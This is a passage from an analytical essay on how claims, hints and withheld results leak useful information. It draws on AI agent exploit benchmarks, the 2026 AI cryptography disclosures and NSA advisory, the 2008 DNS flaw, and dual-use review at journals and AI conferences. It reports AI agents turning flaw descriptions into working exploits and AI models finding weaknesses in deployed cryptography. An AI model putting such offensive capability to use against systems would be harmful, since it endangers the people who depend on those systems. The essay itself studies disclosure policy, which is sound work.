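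The most relevant hint in that study is the weakest, which told agents only the general category of weakness to look for, from a standard list of fewer than 1,000. With it, the total reward value of the flaws found across all eight agents rose from $9,700 to $18,705. A few flaws with large rewards can shift this total, since individual rewards ranged from $10 to more than $30,000. Still, the result suggests that knowing only what kind of flaw to look for can help an agent. Zhang and colleagues also note that the list is short enough for an agent to try every category. In that case, a hint saves computing time, and anyone who can afford the extra computing can do without it.

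Hints do little for an agent that can't act on them. In the 2024 comparison, every other language model and every automated scanner scored zero even with the descriptions. The agents in *ExploitGym* started with a description of each flaw and an input that triggered it, and the best of them still failed on more than 80 per cent of the flaws. That agent broke into the target 226 times, using the flaw it had been given in 157 cases and a different route in the rest. Pointing a capable searcher at one weakness can therefore lead it to others nearby.

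Tests of AI agents doing AI research show the same dependence on skill. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) measures how well agents reproduce human improvements to the training speed of a small language model. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 per cent of the human speed-up on average. With the best combination of hints, OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 46 per cent. DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with individual hints than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and wrote faulty code. *InnovatorBench* (2025) similarly reports that giving an agent the full solution helped on tasks where the difficulty was in exploring possible designs, but hurt on tasks where it was in writing the code.

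Whether it is harder to find a flaw or to exploit it varies even within computer security. For the flaws in *CyberBinGym*, finding was much easier than exploiting. For smart contracts, the programs that manage money on a blockchain, finding flaws seems to be the harder part. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) quotes the conclusion from an earlier test of 14 agent set-ups that discovery "is the primary bottleneck". A signal about where to look would presumably shorten the work much more for smart contracts.

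### Matrix multiplication in 2026

Mathematics should offer cleaner evidence, because a proof needs no laboratory and a claim can circulate before its proof. In October 2026 outside researchers quickly re-proved a result that OpenAI had announced about the exponent of matrix multiplication. This exponent measures how fast the number of arithmetic steps needed to multiply two square tables of numbers grows as the tables get larger. Decades of work had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.371. On 2 October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that 2.25 was achievable when the entries are complex numbers.

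Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that by the end of November, Rafael Pass had given an independent proof that constructs the method explicitly. Houxi Lü had also extended the key step to other number systems, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam had obtained the result for all of them. Shpilka's (2026) *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* was out by 27 October, 25 days after the release.

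These researchers did all of this after OpenAI's proof was public, so they had the method as well as the claim. Even Pass, whose proof takes a different route, could read OpenAI's. The episode shows how quickly experts can absorb and improve a published argument, but not what they would have done with the number 9/4 alone. That number would still have been a considerable hint, since many of them expected the true answer to be 2.

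But Amanov and his colleagues also showed that this kind of argument can't do better than 9/4, which gave others a reason not to spend time pushing it further. In November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better than 9/4, which gives others a reason to stop looking for a better one.

Maier's account contains no case in which outsiders reached a result from the claim alone, and o1 remains the nearest example in AI. Such cases are probably rare because mathematicians get credit for proofs and so have little reason to announce one and withhold it.

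Some evidence suggests that a bare claim of success would help an AI agent. Kang and colleagues studied runs in which agents concluded that a goal was impossible. One model later reached the goal in 10.6 per cent of these runs, compared with 21.8 per cent of runs without such a conclusion. For the other model, the figures were 13.7 and 28.7 per cent. This is only an association. Agents may give up because they are already doing badly, and those that reach this conclusion partway through a run have less time left to succeed. But some of the agents were wrong to call the goal impossible, and a credible report that someone had achieved it might have kept them working.

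A cheap and harmless experiment could directly test whether knowing that a result is possible helps others reach it. Researchers could take mathematical problems that people solved after a model's training data ended, give them to many copies of the same agent, and truthfully tell half of the copies that a proof exists. Any difference in success would come from that claim alone. Another group could also be told the general approach in one sentence, to show how much more a direction helps.

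### What capable AI changes

In software, capable AI shortens the time it takes to turn a detailed hint into a working result. Wijayadi and colleagues write that turning a released patch into an exploit has traditionally taken an expert days or weeks. In *ExploitGym*, successful runs by the two best agents averaged less than an hour. The agents failed far more often than they succeeded, but someone who can make many attempts needs only one to work.

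Signals don't necessarily give more lead time now. In the earlier search model, with one week per trial, narrowing 100 avenues to 5 saved 47.5 weeks. If an AI agent runs each trial ten times as fast, the signal saves less than five weeks, because the agent could have searched the whole list quickly without it. If AI speeds up the building instead, the signal still saves 47.5 weeks, and the searcher needs less time after hearing it. The security tests suggest that AI is speeding up both the trials and the building, in proportions that vary by kind of software.

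The time between signal and result may matter more to defenders than the lead time. If everyone can search and build ten times as fast, a company that used to have months to respond to a worrying announcement may have days, even though the announcement did little to speed up the attacker.

Followers take longer when they have to build a physical weapon. The fission papers appeared in early 1939, but the heavily funded American project did not build a bomb until 1945. The Soviet Union took another four years, even with the American demonstration and stolen design information. Both delays came mainly from building plants and producing fissile material. Among the AI cases, GPT-3 is the closest parallel because its followers were also short of a physical resource, the computing power to train a large model. Meta's 78-day project shows how fast a group could move once it had that computing power.

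Security agents can also try an idea, see within seconds whether it failed, and start again having lost almost nothing. A weapons builder's failed laboratory experiment can use up scarce material or injure the builder, and it may not show what went wrong. The novice study did not establish how much language models help with laboratory work.

*RoboQuest* (2026) tested agents that handle objects and reports that leading models failed most of its tasks but carried out the physical steps reliably when given the hidden information. Typical failures included never opening a hiding place or never weighing a parcel. Missing information was the main obstacle for these simple actions, but the finding does not extend to past weapons programmes, which were stopped by a lack of far harder skills that take years of practice to acquire. The result would become more worrying if machines could do skilled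 laboratory work on instruction, because a project would then depend less on finding people with tacit knowledge, and the lag after a signal could become closer to the lags in software.

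## What withholding a result reveals

Rivals can act on the bare news that something works, as DeepSeek may have done after o1, and they can learn much the same thing from an attempt to hide a dangerous result. Bostrom warned in *Information Hazards* that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. Lewis and colleagues add that imposing secrecy after information has started to spread can draw attention to it.

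How much outsiders learn depends on what they can see. They may notice only that papers have stopped appearing, see a paper with a gap in it, or hear an announcement without details.

### When papers stop appearing

In 1940, shortly before American journals began withholding fission research, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without a neutron striking them, and announced this in an American journal. Historian David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that early in 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, visited the university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no responses, and noticed that the leading researchers in the field had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on it in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet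 Union to resume its own work.

Flerov already believed a bomb might be possible. The missing papers gave him evidence that other governments took the idea seriously, but no new physics. Like Ishii and Harteck, he could use that evidence to argue for official support.

His letter may not have made much difference. In the autumn of 1941, Soviet spies had obtained British documents about a uranium bomb, and the Soviet government did not order the work to resume until September 1942. The documents contained technical findings and probably influenced the decision more than his inference from the absence of published papers.

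Silence is strong evidence of a secret project only when an innocent explanation is unlikely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Flerov had thought a secret foreign project 10 per cent likely, and that the papers had a 90 per cent chance of disappearing if there was one and a 5 per cent chance if there wasn't. Once the papers are gone, the probability of a project is (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 67 per cent. But the war had moved many Western physicists to radar and other work. If that alone gave the papers a 50 per cent chance of disappearing, the probability of a project rises only to 17 per cent.

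Observers of AI companies made a similar inference in late 2026. On 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) described speculation that the companies were withholding cryptography results too dangerous to publish. AI had recently helped prove theorems in many areas of mathematics, but cryptography was conspicuously absent. Cook also gave a reason for doubt. Proving a theorem that most mathematicians already believe doesn't break any encryption, because an attack needs a new idea. The objection was fair, but four days later the US government confirmed that AI companies had told it about unpublished discoveries.

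Some cryptography results had been released. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a newer signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. Publishing harmless results makes later silence easier to interpret, because outsiders know that the company works on the subject and what it normally does with its findings. Similarly, a reader can infer something from an omission in an AI agent's report only by knowing what the agent would usually have included.

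### Gaps that show where to look

A visible redaction reveals more than silence because it shows what kind of material is missing. By asking for cuts to the H5N1 papers, the board showed everyone that the methods were worth having. Managed access can have the same effect. In the DNA-screening case, sorting the withheld files into tiers by hazard helped the custodian decide who should see them, but a public list of the tiers shows which files the researchers consider most dangerous.

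An objection to publication can also confirm a guess. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by journalist Howard Morland on how he thought hydrogen bombs worked. Morland had pieced this together from public sources and interviews. Readers would have had little way of knowing whether he was right if the government hadn't claimed that the article contained secret data, which suggested that he was, at least in part. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed similar material, and the magazine published the article with far more publicity than it would otherwise have had.

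Editors can make a redaction less informative by also redacting harmless work. Suppose that 2 of every 100 papers are dangerous, and that editors cut details from both of them and from 1 harmless paper by mistake. A reader who sees a cut can then infer a 2 in 3 chance that the paper is dangerous. If the editors cut details from 38 harmless papers instead, the chance falls to 1 in 20. But those 38 papers would lose details that other scientists could have used, which few journals would accept.

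An AI model's refusals can also reveal information. If a model would discuss any system except those with a secret weakness, users could identify those systems from its refusals. Broader refusals reveal less, but they interfere with legitimate work more often.

### The DNS flaw of 2008

Computer security has a well-documented case of an announcement without details. In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, found a serious flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts website names into the numerical addresses computers use. The flaw was in the system's design, so it affected products from many companies. On 31 March Kaminsky and other experts met at Microsoft to plan a joint fix.

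The companies released their patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky announced that the flaw existed and asked other researchers not to speculate about it in public until his talk on 6 August. He wanted to give network administrators about a month to install the patches before anyone explained what they fixed.

They got 13 days, because on 21 July Thomas Dullien, a German researcher who was not a DNS specialist, published a nearly correct guess. Matasano, a security company that knew the details, then mistakenly posted an explanation on its blog. It soon took the post down, but copies were already circulating, and working attack code was public within days.

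Dullien is an example of the skilled outsider from the earlier table. He was able to find the flaw but apparently had no reason to look for it until Kaminsky announced that it existed. His guess alone would have left readers unsure, but the leak confirmed it. Anyone who knows a secret can confirm a guess this way, so each extra person in a private briefing adds some risk.

The announcement may still have been the right choice. Administrators could not have installed unreleased patches, and any public patch gives experts something to study. Kaminsky's warning also gave administrators a reason to hurry. The case shows that a secret can last long enough to be useful even if it comes out earlier than planned, as long as defenders can act within days or weeks.

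### The warnings of December 2026

In the cryptography case of 2026, defenders need years. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the case began that summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the US government that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The agencies they told included the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones.

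The secret lasted for months. On 2 December, the NSA (2026) advised the operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today if anyone builds one that is powerful enough. As a second reason for the move, the agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use, but it did not identify the systems.

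The same day, the NSA and two other agencies issued a calmer joint statement. In consultation with the companies, the agencies assessed that recent AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, publicly supported the move to the new standards. Edoardo Persichetti, a specialist in mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". Readers can infer more from a rare warning than from a routine one, and they can infer more from an unusual silence for the same reason.

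Outsiders immediately began interpreting the wording. The next day, Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collected some of their reactions, including detailed inferences about what the companies must have found. He also quoted the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, who wrote that his company had been briefed but could not yet give all the details. The chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

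Some early interpretations were wrong. Two days before the notice, Anthropic had published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the NSA's advice to those papers. The guess was natural, since the notice gave no details and the papers were the only public findings that seemed to fit. But it was unfortunate for defenders, because it suggested that the problem lay in the standards the NSA wanted them to adopt. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes an "information vacuum" that people filled with increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

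### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that answered some of the speculation. The two companies disclosed that:

- weaknesses exist in some of the cryptography that protects the internet;
- the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed;
- they do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and have nothing to do with Anthropic's lattice papers;
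- researchers at the two companies found them separately while testing unreleased models.

The companies withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries, and the names of the affected systems. As Johnson points out, neither the companies nor the government has explained whether the findings break those systems completely or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them.

Most of what the companies disclosed is useful to defenders. If the weakness is in the mathematics, correcting a programming error won't remove it, so an organisation has to replace the algorithm, and it can use the assurance about the NIST standards to choose a replacement. But a hostile searcher can use the same two facts to avoid wasting time on programming errors or on the new standards.

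As with the H5N1 papers, a separate discovery by a second team makes a fluke less likely. It also suggests that finding the weaknesses doesn't depend on luck or on one company's unusual method, so a third laboratory with a strong enough model might find them too. This gives defenders a good reason to hurry, but it also gives rival laboratories a good reason to look for the weaknesses.

The companies may have withheld the dates for a similar reason. If outsiders knew when each discovery happened, they could estimate which generation of models had made it, and a rival could judge whether its own models were good enough to do the same. This explanation is plausible, but the companies didn't give it themselves.

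Correcting rumours also releases information. Suppose a searcher has 64 possible directions, and each true statement about a secret rules out half of those that remain. After five statements only 2 are left, although nobody has described the method. Real statements rarely divide the possibilities so neatly, and some overlap. Officials and companies had good reasons for each correction they made between 2 and 5 December, but a patient reader could combine them.

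On 6 December, VandeHei reported a detail the companies had left out, which was that the laboratories had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If that is accurate, a rival can infer that computing power might be the missing resource, and the need for it limits how many people can act on the signal. Dullien needed only skill and a few days to guess the DNS flaw, whereas someone who learned only which systems were weak in 2026 would still have to do mathematics that had required some of the world's most capable AI models. Ordinary criminals gain very little from that signal. Governments and AI laboratories with strong models and large computing budgets could gain the most.

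### Why defenders needed the warning

The companies could not have fixed the problem quietly, the way the makers of DNA-screening software fixed its flaw before the public knew about it. Encryption is built into so many products that nobody can brief all the affected organisations in private, and each organisation has to find out where it uses the old algorithms before it can replace them. The NSA warned that some devices may be difficult or impossible to update after they are sold.

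Waiting to change encryption is risky even if no attack is possible yet. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. In a rule that cryptographers attribute to Michele Mosca, x is the number of years information must stay secret, y is the number of years an organisation needs to change its encryption, and z is the number of years until an adversary can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, the adversary will be able to read some of the information while it must still be secret. The difference, x + y − z, is the number of years' worth of messages at risk.

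A public warning should reduce y by making organisations hurry, but it may also reduce z by encouraging adversaries to look for an attack. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect for information that must stay secret for 10 years.

| Organisation (illustration) | Years to change encryption | Years until an attack | Years of messages at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public warning | 4 | 12 | 2 |
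| Warning, and it hurries | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Warning, and it does nothing | 4 | 11 | 3 |

The warning helps an organisation if it cuts the time needed to change encryption by more than it brings the attack forward. It harms anyone who can't or doesn't respond. Whether the December warning was worthwhile therefore depends partly on how many people act on it, which is a stricter test than whether they had a right to know.

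The early signs are encouraging. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the change to their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. They knew about the discoveries before the public did, so their decision is weak evidence about the effect of the public warning. Google and Mozilla also sped up their plans after the announcement, according to *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story. All four are among the best-equipped organisations in the world. Otto quotes a security executive who expects the change to be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organisations with less money and fewer staff. These organisations are the most likely to end up in the bottom row.

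Organisations also had reasons to switch algorithms before the warning. An executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and new purchases for national security systems must use the new algorithms from 1 January 2027. The discoveries made the switch more urgent, but many organisations would have made it eventually.

### Whether to pause the research

The government also tried to slow the research itself. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the NSA asked the two companies to stop and to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The NSA reportedly made the request weeks before it became public. According to the Reuters account, Anthropic set the work aside in October, Google effectively stopped in November, and OpenAI also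 paused. VandeHei was less certain that all the companies had complied, and the joint statement does not mention a pause.

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that the NSA is considering going further, with sweeping restrictions on cryptography research by AI companies. In 杨's summary of the proposals, people doing sensitive work would need security clearances, commercial users would find it harder to search for weaknesses with AI, and the agency would see any major code-breaking discovery first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be mandatory or who would enforce them.

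The best argument for restraint is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Spies could steal a result that a company has withheld from publication, but not one that was never produced. A pause also gives organisations time to change their encryption before anyone has a finished attack. Under Mosca's rule, delaying the attack by a year helps as much as completing that change a year sooner.

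*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing down discovery. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, especially when defenders need time to respond. But people trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, and she doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the article declares this interest. The joint statement, whose two authors have an obvious interest in continuing their research, cites her argument.

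Goldwasser's strongest point is about the new standards that the whole world is being told to adopt. If they have a weakness, it would do much less harm if discovered now than after everyone has adopted them. Anthropic's lattice papers test for such weaknesses. She writes that the proposed quantum attack would need astronomical resources to threaten today's systems, and that the research did not improve the known attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems. A broad pause would prevent similar tests along with the more dangerous work.

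Her argument about adversaries is weaker. Slowing American research may not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, but it could delay them if they depend on stolen or published American work. If they do not, a pause only lets them catch up. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's approach would fail because foreign companies could do the same research without restriction. Reuters also cites an estimate that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, a pause of nearly two months could use up about two thirds of the lead, although American models would presumably keep improving in general ability.

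The disagreement therefore depends on how well the laboratories can protect their findings and how close foreign researchers are to making the same discoveries, neither of which the public knows. A narrower policy would serve both sides better than a general pause. A small, well-protected team could study the weaknesses already found while other researchers continued to test the new standards.

Since 2 December, a pause has also been less useful for secrecy. While the discoveries were unknown, stopping the work could reduce the number of people and papers that might reveal them. Now every capable laboratory knows that AI has found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and that the NSA reportedly took them seriously enough to ask for a halt. A foreign official could cite the NSA's proposed rules much as Ishii cited the Geneva ban.

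### Proving a result without showing it

Sceptics can doubt an announcement that gives no details. Cryptographers can remove that doubt while still hiding the method by using a zero-knowledge proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985.

A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Ben is colour-blind and doesn't believe they differ. He shows Anna the balls, puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

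In principle, researchers could prove that they have a calculation with certain properties, such as an attack that needs no more than a stated amount of computing, without publishing the calculation. The proof would reveal little except that the attack is feasible. A screener would find no method in it to remove, but a hostile reader who had thought the attack only 5 per cent likely to be possible would now be almost certain that it was.

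A formal proof that a discovery is real adds most to the hazard when readers would otherwise have doubted the source. Two governments have vouched for the discoveries of 2026, so a proof would change few minds about them. The same proof from an unknown researcher could lead every capable laboratory to pursue a claim that everyone had ignored. Unlike a vague announcement, a proof would also prevent false alarms, but it works only for mathematics and computation. It couldn't have settled the dispute over the botulinum toxin, which depended on a physical experiment.

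A proof also wouldn't end speculation unless it were specific. To reassure or warn the operator of a particular system, it would have to identify the system and show how much computing the attack needs, two of the facts that the agencies and companies chose to withhold.

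## How research is screened before release, and with what results

Security agencies helped decide what the public would learn about the cryptography findings of 2026. Most research gets a much lighter check from a journal, a conference or a preprint server (a website that posts papers before peer review). The people who run these checks rarely flag a paper as a misuse risk, and they publish nearly all the papers they flag.

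### What happens to a risky manuscript

Screening starts when an author declares a possible problem or an editor or peer reviewer spots one. From 2017 to 2019, several journals tested a checklist with a free-text box where authors could describe any dual-use oversight of their work. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, point out that the box could not capture how anyone had assessed the risk, and that it put the whole burden on authors who had already finished their research.

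The editor then needs criteria, and most of those in use date from 2003. That year 32 editors, most of them American, agreed that a journal could change or reject a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefits to society. A report from the US National Academies then listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as making a vaccine ineffective or making a pathogen spread more easily. The 2012 US policy used a similar list. British funders use a wider definition. UKRI's *statement on research with potential misuse risk* covers beneficial research that someone might misuse and research that might cause harm through an accidental release. A broad definition misses less but gives an editor little help. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) concluded in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the dual-use label had not clearly identified which research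 needed extra scrutiny.

In most cases the editor decides, sometimes with specialist advice. Under Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, the publisher may consult experts or send a manuscript to reviewers who assess only the risk of misuse. It declines papers whose risks outweigh their benefits, and it may correct, retract or remove published ones. Palgrave's *Editorial Policies* use the same wording and cover appeals and complaints separately, so an author apparently contests a dual-use decision the same way as any other rejection.

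American editors have had few official options between printing everything and printing nothing. A 1985 presidential directive leaves fundamental research either open or classified. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reports that editors usually publish in full, ask for more detail on safety precautions, and often add an editorial on the work's scientific value. The editorial may reassure other scientists, but it also draws attention to the paper. Authors can still agree to cuts that the government could not easily impose. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, editors have persuaded authors to redact or modify details on several occasions.

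A paper refused by one journal can still be published by another. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of five outlets would independently refuse a hazardous paper 80 per cent of the time. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so an author who tries all five would get the paper out about two times in three. Preprint servers make release easier. *Preprinting Microbiology* urged them in 2017 to adopt dual-use procedures like those of journals, but Sharma and colleagues write that bioRxiv, the main server for biology, still puts speed ahead of detailed risk assessment.

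### How many papers editors flag

Many journals have no screening procedure. Holtcamp describes a survey in which David Resnik and colleagues contacted 400 randomly chosen life-science journals and received 155 replies. Twelve of the journals that replied (7.7 per cent) had a written dual-use policy, and 5.8 per cent had reviewed a dual-use study in the previous five years. One editor had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use". About half of the leading life-science journals now have a relevant policy, compared with 22 per cent of leading AI journals.

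The best collection of counts is in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, in which sociologist Brian Rappert asked why formal reviews had found so little such research. The table includes the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity.

| Reviewer | Period | Submissions | Flagged | Refused as a security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals (sample) | After the 2003 guidelines | 16,000 | 3 | Not given |
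| Nature Publishing Group (biology papers) | 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust (grant proposals) | To the end of 2006 | Not given | 3 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust (grant proposals) | 2009 to early 2014 | Not given | 2 | 0 |

The microbiology journals flagged about 1 manuscript in 5,300 and the Nature group about 1 in 2,600. The Trust turned down the last two proposals, but on grounds of scientific quality. As far as Rappert could tell, no formal review of civilian research since 2003 had found that the risks outweighed the benefits. Later cases look similar. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists four well-known disputes over virus papers, including the H5N1 one, and all four ended in publication.

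Dangerous papers may be so rare that an editor could go an entire career without seeing one. About 20,000 papers in the biomedical database PubMed use the phrase "gain of function" in their title or abstract, but only 15 of them describe experiments that meet the US government's criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research.

Rappert gives several reasons to think that reviews also miss things. Reviewers judge papers one at a time, and since science advances in small steps, somebody can almost always argue that an earlier paper had already suggested the worrying part. A line of research can therefore become dangerous without any single paper looking like the cause. Reviews also depend on scientists noticing the danger in their own work, and most scientists know little about who might misuse it or how. Finally, reviewers tend to assume that research will bring benefits but ask for evidence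 that it could do harm. Because of this, and because there is no agreed way to measure benefit or harm, they will rarely decide against publication.

The counts also leave out what scientists hold back themselves. In a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six said they had changed their research because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16 per cent of those invited responded, and people who worry about the subject were probably more likely to do so, so the true share may be much lower. Even so, more scientists seem to make such decisions privately than appear in the records of formal reviews.

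### How far experts agree

A flag means little if other reviewers would not have raised it. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) tested how far reviewers agree, using 18 experienced reviewers, 49 students and four real projects from iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. Each participant read a packet of four to eight pages on a project, worked through questions adapted from a US government guide, and rated the risk from 1 to 5. Between 8 and 11 of the experienced reviewers rated each project.

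For some projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five levels. The experts also disagreed about what to do, with choices ranging from extra training to stopping the project. When Greene and colleagues asked what percentage of current synthetic biology could be dual-use research of concern, the experts' answers ranged from 3 to 100 per cent. Experts and students gave nearly the same average, 46 and 48 per cent, but the experts' answers varied more, so experience had apparently not led them to a shared standard.

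US policy would not have required a review of any of the four projects, because none involved a listed agent or a listed type of experiment. The competition's organisers still considered one of them a near miss and wrote new rules in response.

The experts in this study worked alone, whereas American institutions use committees of at least five. Discussion may bring members' views closer together, but two committees can still disagree. If 60 per cent of all qualified experts would flag a certain project, and each institution picks five at random and follows the majority, a committee will flag the project 68 per cent of the time. Two committees will reach opposite verdicts 43 per cent of the time, so the answer an author gets could depend on which university they work at.

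### Mousepox, botulinum toxin and horsepox

Three well-known papers show what happens when research doesn't fit the lists. The table applies the 2012 US policy to all three, although the mousepox paper came out long before the policy.

| Paper | Listed agent? | Listed effect? | Main source of worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox (2001) | No | Yes | The finding itself |
| Botulinum "type H" (2013) | Yes | Probably not, since nobody had altered the toxin | The genetic sequence |
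| Horsepox (2018) | No | No, since re-creating a virus counts only if it is a listed one | The publicity |

The policy required both a listed agent and a listed effect, so it would probably not have made anyone review any of them.

In the mousepox case, Australian researchers were trying to control mouse populations by making the animals infertile. They found that their modified virus killed mice, even those vaccinated against mousepox. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and biosecurity specialists worried that the result might carry over to smallpox. A reviewer of the original plan would have seen a proposal for mouse contraception. But Lewis and colleagues report that another group at the same institution thought the outcome was predictable, so a reviewer with the right background might have warned of it in advance.

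By the time there was a manuscript, the hazard was easy to see but hard to remove, because cutting the methods would not have hidden the finding that a vaccine could fail in this way. The Australian government favoured publication mainly because another team might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. As with the H5N1 papers, the benefit lay in the conclusion itself. A warning to well-meaning scientists works only if it reaches all of them, so it could not be limited to a short list of approved readers. Some experts also credited the paper with prompting work on drugs against smallpox. According to Rappert, the Australian scientists have said that other work before 2001 and their own later work pointed to the same conclusion, yet neither attracted much notice. That suggests people were responding to the publicity as much as to the hazard.

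The botulinum researchers consulted several US government agencies before withholding the toxin's sequence, and they planned to release it once someone had developed an antitoxin. But the secrecy hindered work on antitoxins, so this condition was partly self-defeating.

The decision also assumed that existing antitoxins did not work, which other laboratories later contradicted. Before announcing that a poison has no treatment, a journal could reasonably ask a second laboratory to confirm it in confidence. That would have protected the public from the false signal as well as from the data. Lewis and colleagues also think the stakes were lower than in the mousepox case. They write that the toxin could at worst have become a new weapon of terror, whereas a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, so publishing the mousepox result needed larger benefits to justify it.

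In 2018 a team published an account of assembling horsepox, another relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, accepts that specialists already knew this was possible, because others had assembled far larger genomes. But most people would not have made the connection to dangerous viruses until news articles explained it. An editor who asked only whether the method was new would have found little to object to. The timing also limited what an editor could do, because biosecurity specialists were already publishing on the implications in 2017.

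Esvelt argues that experts who heard about the project early enough could have suggested safer ways to get the same benefits. For example, the team might have reported how well horsepox worked as a vaccine without mentioning where the virus came from. This would have removed the signal as well as the method, whereas redaction seldom removes the signal. But other scientists would not have known how the team made the virus, and would have had trouble checking or repeating the work. In his own article, Esvelt complains that hazardous material is easy to find online and says he deliberately cites none of it, because each new link makes the details a little easier to reach.

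### Ethics review at AI conferences

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which began asking about harm only recently. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) records that NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring a broader impact statement that year, and that ICLR followed with a code of ethics for 2021. NeurIPS soon replaced the separate statement with a checklist. Its reviewers can refer a paper to ethics reviewers, who advise the organisers but don't make the final decision. The ethics reviewers consider privacy, bias and the treatment of research participants as well as misuse.

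The NeurIPS checklist guidance asks authors to mention harmful applications that follow directly from their work, but not remote ones. This makes authors think about misuse and gives reviewers something to assess. But a paper may then appear with a description of a possible misuse that nobody had noticed. Zhang and colleagues candidly called the novice study an attention hazard in their impact statement, which readers of the paper can also see. A conference could avoid publicizing possible misuses by letting authors describe them privately.

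The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also recommended that the field keep a record of papers rejected because of their risk, with figures on their subfields and their authors' institutions. Rappert found that nobody in biology systematically collects data on the outcomes of reviews, and these figures would help fill a similar gap in AI. Publishing totals would be enough, and a public list of titles would guide readers to the most worrying work. The institute warned that impact statements could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research if authors wrote them only to avoid rejection.

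### Screening with software

The simplest automatic screen searches for keywords, and how much it removes depends heavily on how strict it is. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) describes a keyword filter for removing risky material from language model training data. On CORD-19, a large collection of coronavirus papers, the mildest of its three settings removed 0.46 per cent of the records, the middle one 20.87 per cent and the strictest 70.40 per cent. A journal that screened submissions with the strictest setting would delay most papers on a pandemic.

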